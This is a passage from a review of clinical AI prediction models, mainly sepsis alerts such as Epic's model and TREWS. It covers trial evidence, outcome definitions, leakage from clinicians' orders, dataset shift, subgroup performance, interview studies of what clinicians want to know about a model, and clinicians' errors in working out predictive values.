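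Two randomized studies found faster treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes one with 598 emergency patients with sepsis. For 285 of them, staff saw a sepsis flag in the record and the software notified a pharmacist. These patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours under usual care, and spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. The study tested the flag and the pharmacist together, so its results don't separate their effects.

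This appears to be the independent study that Epic (2021) welcomed as evidence that its sepsis model led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. If so, the same version that performed poorly in Michigan helped patients at another hospital that had set up a good response to its predictions. This is possible because a weak model can still prompt useful action, and the benefit of any model depends on whether staff act on it.

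The other trial, at a hospital in Thailand, compared 256 patients treated with an alert with 318 treated without it. With the alert, 68.4% of patients received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% without it, but the median time was only four minutes shorter (46 minutes instead of 50). The model ranked patients well, with an AUC of 0.93, but staff were already treating most patients quickly, so there was little delay to reduce.

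A larger trial of a deterioration model, CONCERN, randomized hospital units and reported that patients on units with the system had about a one-third lower risk of death than patients on other units. At Stanford, Gallo and colleagues compared patients whose scores fell just above the alert threshold with those just below it, who should have been similarly ill. Those above it were about 10 percentage points less likely to need a rapid response call or intensive care, or to have a cardiac arrest. This comparison is more convincing than a simple before-and-after study, but it applies only to patients near the threshold.

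Most studies that report fewer deaths from sepsis did not assign patients at random. The best known concerns TREWS, a warning system that monitored about 590,000 patients at five hospitals. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that, among patients who had an alert, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on it within three hours than when they did not. Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming sepsis management*, point out that there was no group without the system and that other differences between the patients could explain the result. For example, doctors may respond faster when sepsis is obvious, and those patients may also be easier to treat.

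Before-and-after studies can also mislead, because alerts can lead staff to diagnose milder cases, which can lower the death rate among diagnosed patients even if care hasn't improved. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* describes a study in which the death rate among emergency patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after nurses began receiving alerts. Another study, of Epic's first sepsis model, found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital. Dutta and colleagues doubt the second result because the researchers identified sepsis from billing codes, which could include these milder cases.

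Suppose 20 of 100 patients with recorded sepsis die. If a sepsis alert then leads doctors to record another 50 mild cases, of whom 2 die, mortality among patients with recorded sepsis falls from 20% to about 15%, even though the alert has saved no one. A trial can avoid this error by randomizing patients or units and counting deaths among everyone the model scores, not only those diagnosed with sepsis.

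Neither Wong and colleagues nor Dutta and colleagues tested whether alerts from version 2 of Epic's sepsis model improve survival or other outcomes. Hundreds of hospitals already use the model, but both groups call for studies of its effect on patients.

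## How training data, outcome definitions and inputs affect performance

Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.82 in one health system and 0.92 in another. A clinician whose hospital has not validated the model cannot know how well it would perform there, but can make a better guess by learning which patients the developers studied, how they defined sepsis and what information the model uses.

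### Which patients the developers studied

A clinician can tell from a model's exclusion criteria which patients' scores to distrust. If the developers excluded women in labour, for example, no data support the score the software gives a woman in labour.

Exclusions can also make test results look better. When Wong and colleagues left out patients who became septic in the first hour without a blood count, Michigan's sepsis rate fell from 5.9% to 4.1%. Papareddy and colleagues report a more serious complaint about TREWS, the warning system associated with fewer deaths when users responded quickly. Critics later objected that its evaluation excluded false detections and patients who had received antibiotics before the alert. A nurse can't learn what most of her alerts will be like from such an evaluation.

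Where the training data came from matters because models can learn local habits along with signs of disease. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, mention a model for finding hip fractures that relied on which scanner and technician produced the image. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) looked for a similar problem by testing predictions up to 100 hours before sepsis began, when there should be little sign of it. In intensive care data from Berlin, performance fell towards chance, as expected. In MIMIC-IV, an American dataset, performance stayed high, which may mean the model was using general signs of poor health or peculiarities of the site.

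The training dates matter because treatment changes. Finlayson and colleagues note that statins, which lower cholesterol, left older cardiovascular models miscalibrated.

The number of patients who had the event is a better measure of whether a training dataset is large enough than the total number of patients. If a model was trained on 20,000 hospital stays and 0.5% of them included the event, the developers had only 100 cases to learn from. If they also tried 50 inputs, they had two cases per input, and the model could easily have learned noise. The small heart attack model whose predictions were so uncertain was trained on data that included only 35 deaths.

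### Billing codes and clinical criteria for sepsis

Developers need to label each past patient as having had the event or not. This is easy for death, but sepsis has no single agreed standard, as Papareddy and colleagues point out, and two common methods identify different people.

One way to label sepsis cases is to use billing codes. After a patient goes home, a coder reads the notes and assigns diagnoses for payment, so the label depends on what the doctor wrote. It also depends on payment rates. Finlayson and colleagues report that higher payment for sepsis led to a measurable rise in recorded diagnoses. Discharge codes don't show when sepsis began, so developers need another rule to decide which of the model's scores came early enough.

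The other method applies clinical criteria to the record. Wong and colleagues used a version of Sepsis-3, an international definition. It required a culture of blood or another body fluid and at least two doses of antibiotics, given close together, as evidence that doctors suspected infection. It also required a rise of two or more points in the SOFA score, which measures organ failure, around the same time. Large datasets often lack some of the measurements that SOFA needs, so other researchers use a simplified version, which can label patients differently.

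Four invented patients show how the methods can disagree:

| Patient | Billing code | Sepsis-3 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Mr Ellis has pneumonia, cultures, a week of antibiotics and failing kidneys, but his doctor writes only "pneumonia" and "kidney injury" | No sepsis | Sepsis |
| Mrs Frost has a urinary infection and a fever, her organs work normally, and her doctor writes "sepsis" | Sepsis | No sepsis |
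| Mr Grant has worsening heart failure and gets cultures and two doses of antibiotics before doctors rule out infection | No sepsis | Sepsis |
| Ms Hale dies of sepsis that nobody suspects or treats | No sepsis | No sepsis |

If the software flags Mr Ellis and Mr Grant, both alerts count as false under the billing codes but correct under the clinical criteria. Wong and colleagues think "nonclinical outcome labels" may be one reason version 1 did worse in independent tests than in Epic's own tests.

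Ms Hale is the patient an alert could help most, yet neither method would count her as a missed case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leaves out patients with sepsis who never received cultures and antibiotics. Sensitivity in such a study is therefore the share of eventually treated cases that the model flagged. The study cannot show how many untreated cases the model would have found.

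The outcome definition also determines whether an alert counts as early. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, showed 153 clinicians at three medical centres descriptions based on eight real cases. The clinicians recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. At MetroHealth, version 2's correct alerts came a median of 4.2 hours before that point, nearly three hours later than these clinicians would have treated.

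However, people reading a case description in a survey are already paying attention to that patient. In the live data from the four health systems, correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that staff had recognized sepsis, which suggests that clinicians on a busy ward act later than they would in a survey. A clinician should still ask what an advertised "six hours' warning" is measured from.

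### When cost stood in for illness

The best-known example of a badly chosen outcome comes from a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients with complex needs for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically for the extra help.

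Obermeyer and colleagues linked an algorithm's risk scores to medical records and found that, at the score where patients automatically qualified for extra care, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. The algorithm predicted future health costs, which its makers used as a substitute for health needs. Because Black patients had less access to care, less money was spent on them than on equally sick White patients, so they received lower scores. Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, but would have made up 46.5% without the bias.

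Ordinary validation would not have revealed the problem. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* explains that the algorithm was well calibrated for cost in both groups, so Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. The error appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with illness. The manufacturer confirmed the finding in more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health. This version reduced the bias by more than four-fifths on one measure.

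Hospital models can have a milder form of this problem. Transfer to intensive care, for example, depends on a doctor's decision and a free bed as well as on how ill the patient is. If a model predicts only transfers, a patient who deteriorates but stays on the ward counts as event-free, and the model may learn to give similar patients low scores.

### Clinicians' own orders as inputs

Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor sees a confused, feverish patient at 2:00, suspects sepsis and orders cultures and antibiotics. The antibiotic order raises the patient's score, and an alert appears at 2:15. At 3:00 the patient meets the sepsis criteria. An evaluator would count this as a correct prediction made 45 minutes ahead, although the doctor already suspected sepsis before the alert appeared.

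Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much this matters. They studied 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, cultures or a blood lactate test before the patient met the criteria. The researchers calculated version 1's performance three times, each time using only the scores up to a certain point:

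| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first order that suggested suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row includes scores from after sepsis had begun, when a prediction is no longer useful. In the last row, the model does no better than chance. Its PPV is 5%, and 4.9% of all stays involved sepsis, so a patient with an alert was about as likely to have sepsis as the average patient.

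The use of orders as inputs explains only part of this fall. An earlier cutoff also leaves the model with less data. The typical patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first suspicious order, and 79 by the time they met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUC fell by 0.15, so more than half of that drop might have happened even if the model had not used clinicians' orders. The cutoff is also imperfect, because 38% of the lactate orders came from order sets (standard bundles of orders) and some may have been routine.

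Version 1 failed, but version 2 kept most of its accuracy on a similar test, so software may still be able to detect sepsis before doctors do. Because the two versions performed differently, a clinician needs to see this kind of test done for the model she uses.

Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, explain why the usual checks miss the problem. Developers already look for data leakage, the use of information that would not have been available at the time of the prediction, such as a discharge code. They can find it by checking the times in the record. A culture order passes this check because it was in the record when the software calculated the score. But if staff use the model before anyone suspects sepsis, the suspicion that led to the order may be missing.

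The case for keeping such inputs is that they contain real information. Experienced nurses and doctors act on signs the record may not capture, such as a patient's colour or manner. Yang and colleagues cite research on about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models using only administrative data and records of staff activity performed nearly as well as published models using the full record. CONCERN deliberately uses nurses' behaviour, and its trial found a lower risk of death on units that had the system. Even if a nurse is already worried, the system can alert a doctor who is elsewhere.

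A model that relies on clinicians' actions can be good enough for that purpose, or for deciding which of several patients already under investigation is at most risk. Yang and colleagues accept such a model for ranking patients by risk where care works as it did in the evaluation. They do not accept the same results as evidence that it can find patients whom nobody suspects, which requires a test without the clues that clinicians' actions provide. They also warn that these clues may be missing where staff are stretched and slow to order tests, though such places may need the most help. If a hospital starts ordering lactate for every feverish patient, the order no longer indicates that someone is worried.

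### Missing values

A missing test result can also be informative. Doctors are less likely to order a lactate test for a patient who looks well, so a missing result in the training data may be associated with low risk. If developers drop every patient with a missing value, the remaining group will be sicker than the patients on the ward. If they substitute a normal value, the model will often be right for patients who were too well to need the test, but wrong for those who had just arrived or whose sample the laboratory lost.

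The Care Assessment Needs model, which the US Veterans Health Administration uses for primary care patients, handles missing values in two ways. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) lists the model's inputs, which group an unknown pulse with pulses of 60 to 89. If a clinic replaces visits with telephone calls, the model will score a veteran with an unmeasured racing pulse as if the pulse were normal. For albumin, a blood protein, "no result" has its own category. This lets the model learn what a missing test usually means, but that meaning can change.

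Clinicians have reason to trust a low score less when the patient has few recent measurements. Taking the missing measurements may be more useful than studying the score.

### Changes in patients and practice

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first patient with COVID-19, the University of Michigan's hospital turned off its sepsis alerts. Nurses had reported that there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted version 1's alerts at hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan. They compared the week three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case with the week three weeks after it:

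| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Patients with an alert each day | 9% | 21% |

Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the Michigan committee that made the decision, attribute the false alerts there to dataset shift. Dataset shift is a mismatch between the data used to build a model and the data it now receives. Many patients now had a fever from a virus, so fever was a weaker sign of bacterial sepsis than before. The count of alerts does not prove this explanation, because it did not separate correct alerts from false ones. Hospitals had also cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and some alerts may have identified people in real danger. But staff were meant to respond even to those alerts with a routine designed for bacterial sepsis.

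Most changes are less obvious than a pandemic. Finlayson and colleagues' other examples include a more sensitive blood test for heart damage, a software update that alters the definition of an input, and a new order set. Frontline staff may hear of such changes before the people who maintain the model. *Validation is not enough* (2026) proposes watching for workflow changes through signs such as missing inputs and late data, which a hospital can monitor without waiting for outcomes.

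Kolla and colleagues evaluated the veterans' model, which predicts hospital admission or death within 90 days, on 27.8 million yearly scores from 2016 to 2020. Among the 10% of patients with the highest scores, the PPV fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, with no significant change before the pandemic. The AUC stayed stable throughout, but calibration worsened for the patients at highest risk.

Much of this decline follows from Bayes' theorem, because the share of veterans with the event fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. Changes in hospital use during the pandemic partly explain that fall. Even with sensitivity and specificity fixed at their 2016 values, it would have lowered the PPV to about 15%. A rule that always flags the top tenth will flag more people without the event when fewer people have it. Retraining the model without the inputs that had changed most did not reduce the drift, so removing suspect inputs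 is not a reliable fix.

In other settings too, a model can fail in practice while its AUC stays stable. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) tested a model that uses emergency triage data to predict how many beds a hospital will need. The model was trained on data from 2016 and 2017, when its average daily error was 0.04 beds. Over the next six years, the error averaged 7.42 beds, though the AUC rose slightly, from 0.86 to 0.88.

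An old model can still be useful, however. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026) used Hong Kong data to train a separate model on each year from 2008 to 2017, then tested them all on patients from 2018. The model trained on 2008 data had an AUC of 0.85, and the best, trained on 2013 data, had 0.88. The age of the training data seems to have made little difference to how well the models ranked patients by risk of death, but AUC doesn't measure whether the predicted risks matched actual death rates. A clinician with an old model therefore needs a recent PPV or calibration plot more than a model trained on newer data.

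### Differences between groups of patients

Overall sensitivity can hide poor results in a small group. If a model flags 779 of 950 patients with sepsis in one ethnic group (82%) but only 20 of 50 in another (40%), its overall sensitivity is still about 80%. The model may do worse in the smaller group because its training data included few such patients, or because the same input means something different in them. In older people, for instance, medication that slows the heart could mask the fast heart rate that would otherwise be a warning sign.

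Reporting performance separately for each group would reveal a gap this large, but estimates for small groups are imprecise. The next table shows what the 95% confidence interval would be for each racial category at MetroHealth if the model had flagged about 60% of sepsis cases in every category. The case counts come from Wong and colleagues' study of version 2.

| Category | Sepsis cases | Interval for a sensitivity of about 60% |
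|---|---|---|
| White | 1,129 | 57–63% |
| Black | 560 | 56–64% |
| Asian | 30 | 42–75% |
| Other | 7 | 25–84% |

MetroHealth contributed 103,818 encounters, more than any other system in the study, but had too few Asian patients with sepsis to distinguish a sensitivity of 45% from one of 75%. Sensitivity is calculated only from patients with sepsis, so the 1,170 Asian patients without it would help estimate specificity but don't narrow the confidence interval for sensitivity.

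Wong and colleagues compared AUCs by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found that performance mostly varied with how common sepsis was in each group. They found no major departures from this pattern that suggested a separate effect of any of these characteristics. This is reassuring for the large groups, but a real difference in a small group could easily have gone unnoticed. Combining all four health systems would give 198 Asian patients with sepsis and narrow the interval to about 53–67%, but the result would be an average across hospitals where the score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37.

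## What clinicians say they need in interviews and surveys

A clinician deciding whether to believe an alert has good reason to care which patients the developers studied and how they defined the event, but she may not think to ask. Researchers have mostly used interviews to find out what clinicians do ask for, usually with 7 to 27 people per study. The answers vary with the interviewees' jobs and whether they had used the kind of tool they were discussing.

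### Hypothetical alerts in Toronto

Much of this research follows *What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019), which reports interviews with ten doctors at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The interviewers described imaginary situations. In one, an alarm warned an intensive care doctor that a patient was about to have a cardiac arrest, which the doctor had not suspected.

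The doctors said they would consider sensitivity and specificity when deciding whether to start using a tool, and would decide whether to keep using it by how often it was right about their own patients. All ten wanted to know which measurements a prediction was based on, so that they could compare them with their own assessment. They would accept a model that was sometimes wrong if they understood why.

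Personal experience is a slow way to judge a model whose alerts are mostly false. Wong and colleagues found a PPV of 13% for version 2 of Epic's sepsis model in Michigan. At that rate, a doctor who received alerts about ten different patients would have a one-in-four chance of seeing ten false alarms. At the 26% found in Oregon, the chance would be one in 20. Two doctors using the same software could therefore form opposite opinions of it by chance. Experience is an even poorer guide to sensitivity, because the software sends no alerts about the patients it misses.

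The doctors also liked the idea of a certainty score and suggested that the software could report only the predictions it was very certain of. The interviewers had a prepared question about whether knowing the model's confidence would change the doctor's reaction, so the idea may not have come from the doctors. "Very certain" is also ambiguous. It could mean a high predicted risk, and raising the alert threshold would select those predictions. Or it could mean a narrow uncertainty interval, which a low-risk patient can also have.

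### Clinicians and AI experts in the Netherlands

*Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* examines more directly what clinicians want to know about a model. Simone Mingels and colleagues at Maastricht University interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts between August and November 2024. The clinicians worked in internal medicine, oncology, gastroenterology, cardiology and radiology, and five of them had experience with prediction models. The experts had developed AI for health care or helped hospitals introduce it.

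After answering some open questions, each participant read about one model in three formats: a Model Card, which developers mainly write for each other; a Model Facts label, meant for clinicians; and the TRIPOD-AI checklist for journal articles. The researchers grouped the answers into four themes: the population behind the model, clinically meaningful performance, warnings and limits, and accessible design.

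Most participants wanted to compare the patient in front of them with the patients in the training data. They asked where the data came from and which patients the developers had left out. Clinicians thought the checklist's section on class imbalance (very unequal numbers in different groups) was important but too technical. One wondered whether a model trained only on patients with stage N1 cancer would suit a patient at stage N2.

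Both groups noticed that the Model Facts example did not give the number of patients in the training data. One clinician wanted this number in order to "estimate how good it is". The number of those patients who had the event the model predicts would be more useful.

When discussing performance, the clinicians mainly complained that the AUC lacked context. Some wanted sensitivity and specificity reported with the corresponding thresholds. Participants in both groups suggested describing results as false positives and false negatives, which they thought clinicians would find more familiar. One clinician could work out what the measures meant each time, but couldn't say straight away whether a result was good. The experts suggested an uncertainty band to show when the model was dealing with an unusual case. One expert conceded that developers often try to maximize the AUC for the whole population.

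Clinicians also wanted to know when a model was "good enough" to base a treatment decision on. No developer can answer that for every use, because the answer depends on the decision threshold, which is the risk at which staff would act. But a developer can give the PPV and NPV at each alert threshold, so that a hospital can compare them with its own decision threshold.

Participants liked that the formats had room for limitations and inappropriate uses, but many experts said that developers fill in these sections too vaguely. A developer with little clinical background may not know which misuses are dangerous. The experts thought it would be safest for the software to block predictions for patients outside the intended group.

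Clinicians disagreed about who should decide whether to use a model for a patient unlike those in its training data. Some thought the decision should be theirs, and one pointed out that a person of 72 can be in better shape than someone in their sixties. That is a good argument about the patient, but if the developers had no training patients over 70, they have no evidence that the model works for a fit 72-year-old. Clinicians were also divided over pop-up warnings, because staff already tired of pop-ups might not read them. They expected disclaimers to go unread too.

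Of the three formats, participants liked the Model Card least and the first page of Model Facts most. But they thought Model Facts should also include the exclusions, class balance and number of patients, as the TRIPOD-AI example did. One clinician would use TRIPOD-AI for background and Model Facts when applying the model in the clinic. Others said they might as well read the whole paper instead of the TRIPOD-AI version. Participants recommended putting a short summary inside the clinical software, with more detail for anyone who wanted it.

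This ranking is weak evidence for any one format. Everyone saw the examples in the same order, which may have influenced their opinions. The researchers also deliberately varied the layout, with bullet points in one example, prose in another and a table in the third, so people who preferred Model Facts may have liked its content or just its layout.

### A second reading of the same interviews

Mingels (2026) reanalyzed these 16 interviews without adding participants, so any finding the two papers share still rests on 16 people. The reanalysis uses ideas from science and technology studies, which examines how social life and technology shape each other, to look at how participants decided what knowledge was relevant and who was responsible.

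On this reading, clinicians mainly wanted to know how to use a model's output and act on it in their existing work, while the experts put more weight on technical characteristics and performance metrics. Clinicians considered a model worthwhile if it gave them new insights that fitted the situation, whereas developers looked to the metrics. Clinicians largely left trust and accountability to institutions, yet they reported little legal or organizational support for dealing with errors.

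The original study's questions probably explain some of the difference in emphasis. Its interviewers asked about information and gave participants three documents full of technical detail, so clinicians could be expected to talk about training data and metrics. Someone reading a document may notice that a number is missing without needing it at work. Eini-Porat, Amir and colleagues (2022), in *Tell me something interesting*, had already criticized research on intensive care models for treating prediction as a goal in itself and paying little attention to clinicians' roles and tasks.

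### Tools that clinicians already knew

Clinicians who have used a tool can describe problems they might not think of when asked about a hypothetical one. Thai (2026) reports 27 interviews with nurses and other clinicians at Singapore General Hospital who had used CARES-ML, a model that predicts death within 30 days of surgery and intensive care stays of more than 24 hours. The hospital has used it routinely since 2023.

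Users thought CARES-ML could help in ambiguous cases but saw little benefit in routine ones. They found the risk outputs so generic that they added little to their own judgement. They lacked clear instructions on what to do with a result, and it was unclear whose job it was to act on it. They also could not see clearly what went into the model, and there was little evidence at the time about its effect on patients. CARES-ML had already been validated, so evidence of accuracy alone did not satisfy them.

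The VOCAL-Penn score estimates the risk that a patient with cirrhosis will die or that their liver disease will get worse after surgery. Clinicians usually look it up and type in the values themselves. Khan, Bolas and Mahmud (2025), in *Five essential features for adoption of clinical risk prediction tools*, interviewed 22 clinicians, of whom 18 already knew the score and 9 used it regularly. The clinicians wanted few inputs and a result in under a minute, preferably inside the health record.

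These clinicians also cared about the evidence. One trusted the score because it was more accurate than the older Mayo score, and another because researchers had validated it in other health systems. One worried that the data came from US veterans and included too few women. The large number of patients in the training data had helped persuade one clinician's colleagues. But 15 of the 22 were liver specialists and nearly all worked at academic centres, so they may have been unusually interested in validation studies.

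For *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* (2024), Blythe, Naicker and colleagues interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors at two Brisbane hospitals. Both hospitals used Q-ADDS, which turns a patient's vital signs into a score from 0 to 8 or more. The score determines what staff must do, from taking observations more often to calling the emergency team. In 2019 the larger hospital had about 150,000 alerts for 116,000 admissions.

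The doctors found the scores arbitrary and would have preferred the probability of a particular event. The nurses were less interested in probabilities and wanted recommendations on how to respond to each score. Blythe and colleagues think the difference may reflect their roles, since nurses receive the alerts and doctors respond to them.

Clinicians in Brisbane also wanted context that the display left out, such as trends, medication and what was normal for the patient. A junior doctor gave the example of a patient with no symptoms whose systolic blood pressure is usually 95. If it drops to 89, just below the alert threshold of 90, the nurse has to notify the doctor in the middle of the night.

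Experienced nurses wanted recommendations but complained that fixed protocols discouraged critical thinking. Several had seen staff fail to act on their own suspicions because the score had not reached the threshold. Knowing the software's sensitivity could help, because a nurse who knows that it misses four cases in ten has a good reason not to wait for an alert. However, none of the study's six themes concerns accuracy figures.

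Performance figures are still necessary when clinicians want guidance. An instruction to examine every flagged patient within 30 minutes is sensible only if enough of the alerts are right and the ward has enough staff. Whoever writes the instruction needs to know the PPV and the expected number of alerts, even if the nurse who follows it never sees them.

### Counts from Australian intensive care

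Rahman (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who worked in intensive care in five Australian states and territories. Eleven had used some form of decision support, but none of it used AI. They looked at a prototype that predicts deterioration up to eight hours ahead and lists the main factors behind each prediction. The study gives the number of people who raised each point:

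| Point raised | Participants, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Trust grows when the tool agrees with their own reasoning | 12 |
| Trust depends on repeated use and consistent performance | 11 |
| The tool should show data they can act on, such as trends | 10 |
| Trust depends on evidence and clinical usefulness | 9 |
| The tool should include the patient's history and other illnesses | 9 |
| Explanations should be simple, short and optional | 7 |
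| The tool should show its certainty and possible bias | 6 |
| Accurate predictions matter more than accurate explanations | 6 |

The eight people who did not mention certainty may not have been interested in it, or may not have thought of it. One doctor would trust a tool sooner if it had outperformed clinicians in a similar hospital with similar electronic systems, which is close to asking for local validation. Another would trust the software to list which patients to see first, but not to choose drugs or doses.

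Participants saw two explanations of the same prediction, produced by different methods. The differences between them caused little concern as long as the prediction was accurate, and in both scenarios it was. A clinician at the bedside does not yet know whether a prediction is correct, and conflicting explanations might worry her more if the model had been wrong before.

### When trust or metrics mattered little

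Tonekaboni and colleagues treated trust as central, but Blythe and colleagues report that their participants did not share this concern. One possible reason is that the Brisbane hospitals required staff to respond to Q-ADDS whether they trusted it or not. Another is that Q-ADDS is a simple score based on familiar vital signs, so staff had less reason to distrust it, even though nurses complained that nobody at the hospital seemed to understand how it worked.

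Other clinicians are content to have someone else check a model. Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, interviewed 11 Dutch clinicians about AI in general. Three of the eight who discussed trust said it comes automatically once a device has been tested, certified and approved. The researchers compare this to trusting laboratory results without knowing how the equipment works. Yet in five of the 11 interviews, clinicians brought up background facts such as the training data, validation or sample size unprompted.

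Clinicians can reasonably rely on others to check a model if those people have done so, but at 15% of US hospitals with predictive software, the person surveyed did not know whether anyone had.

Metrics also mattered little to several participants in *Acceptance of Automated Social Risk Scoring in the Emergency Department* (Mazurenko, Hirsh and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked eight emergency clinicians, eight other staff (including nurses) and eight patients about a hypothetical model that would identify patients with social needs, such as food or housing. Several clinicians and staff said they would judge the model by whether its results matched what they saw in the patient. They did want to know where the data came from and how often the model would be updated.

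Staff worried that the model would flag too many people and waste resources, while patients feared that it would miss people who needed help. In terms of the two-by-two table, staff were concerned about low PPV and patients about low sensitivity.

Clinicians in Toronto, Australia and this emergency department considered agreement with clinical judgement important, but it is a risky way to test a model. Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model could seem to confirm a doctor's judgement because it used her antibiotic orders as an input, yet it did no better than chance before the first order that suggested sepsis was suspected. A model can help most when it flags a patient nobody is worried about, which is also when clinicians who rely on agreement are most likely to dismiss it.

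### What these interviews cannot settle

Interviews can uncover needs that researchers had not thought of, but they are a poor way to measure how common those needs are. Six of the 14 Australians asked for information about certainty or bias. Even if the 14 had been a random sample, the share of all intensive care clinicians who would ask for it could be anywhere from about 20% to 70%. A survey of 400 randomly chosen clinicians would narrow that range to about five percentage points either side of the estimate. It could also have respondents choose which five facts to keep on a label. The Maastricht researchers call for larger quantitative studies that could compare professions and specialties.

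None of these samples was random. The Maastricht researchers invited 26 clinicians and 18 declined, most often without giving a reason, though eight said they had no time. Those who agreed all worked at academic medical centres or a specialized institute, and were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. The Toronto doctors were already familiar with machine learning tools. Bourdeaux, Brigden and Santos-Rodriguez (2024) interviewed only seven intensive care clinicians, in groups.

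Nurses are often the first to receive an alert, but many of the interviewees who had the most to say about training data and validation were doctors. Practical guidance was more prominent in the Brisbane and Singapore studies, which included nurses. This difference may not be due to profession, because both studies also looked at tools in daily use. Half of the 14 participants in the Australian interviews were nurses, and nine of the 14 raised evidence and clinical usefulness.

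It is also easy to ask for more information in an interview. Clinicians in the Maastricht study wanted exclusions, patient numbers, thresholds and graphs, but many also said that they or their coworkers would not have time to read about a model. These interviews can't show whether a doctor would open a document with this information during a shift, or treat a patient differently after reading it.

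Clinicians may not know what to ask for, either. The Maastricht researchers interviewed AI experts partly because they thought many of the clinicians in their study didn't understand AI well enough to describe their needs fully. Even so, the themes from that study and from the VOCAL-Penn and Brisbane studies don't include how developers defined the event or whether PPV is calculated per patient or per individual score. Either detail can change a hospital model's PPV severalfold.

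| Group | What they asked for | How consistently |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors and other clinicians considering a model | Who was in the training data, how many there were, and whether anyone had validated the model | Raised in the Maastricht and VOCAL-Penn studies, and unprompted in 5 of 11 interviews by Röber and colleagues |
| The same group | Sensitivity and specificity | Some clinicians in Maastricht, who wanted the thresholds too; in Toronto, mainly for deciding whether to start using a tool |
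| Doctors who respond to alerts | A probability instead of a score | Brisbane only |
| Nurses who receive alerts | Advice on what to do, with room for their own judgement | Brisbane; users in Singapore, including nurses, also wanted clearer instructions |
| Intensive care doctors and nurses | Evidence that the tool is useful | 9 of 14 in the interviews by Rahman |
| The same group | The certainty of a prediction | 6 of 14, counted together with possible bias; Toronto doctors also liked the idea when asked |
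| AI experts | Performance metrics, uncertainty bands and a locked scope | One set of eight interviews, analysed twice |
| Emergency department patients | Assurance that the model would not miss people or treat them unfairly | One study with eight patients, by Mazurenko and colleagues |

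## Experiments on how clinicians understand and use the information

Some of the clinicians in Maastricht asked for sensitivity and specificity with their thresholds. Experiments can test whether clinicians understand these figures and make better decisions with them. Researchers have studied clinicians' understanding since the 1970s, mostly with diagnostic tests, but the arithmetic is the same for a model's alert.

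### Working out a predictive value

In 1978 Casscells and colleagues published a question that researchers still use. A disease affects 1 in 1,000 people, and a test for it has a false positive rate of 5%. What is the chance that a person with a positive result has the disease?

Among 1,000 people, one has the disease and about 50 of the other 999 test positive, so the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease is about 1 in 51, or 2%. The question leaves out the test's sensitivity, but that doesn't justify a much higher answer, because the 2% already assumes that the test finds every case.

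Manrai and colleagues repeated the question in 2014. Only 14 of the 61 physicians, hospital staff and medical students they asked gave the right answer, according to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*. The most common answer, given by 27 people, was 95% (Greenspun, 2015, *Medicine's uncomfortable relationship with math*). These respondents probably subtracted the 5% false positive rate from 100% and mistook the result, which is the specificity, for the PPV.

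Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) found the same mistake in a larger survey, *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*. They asked 553 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in primary care a version of the question. This version gave the test's sensitivity (100%) and specificity (95%), yet at least three-quarters answered 95% or more. The typical respondent also thought that a patient with a negative result still had a 5% chance of disease, although a test with 100% sensitivity misses nobody who has the disease.

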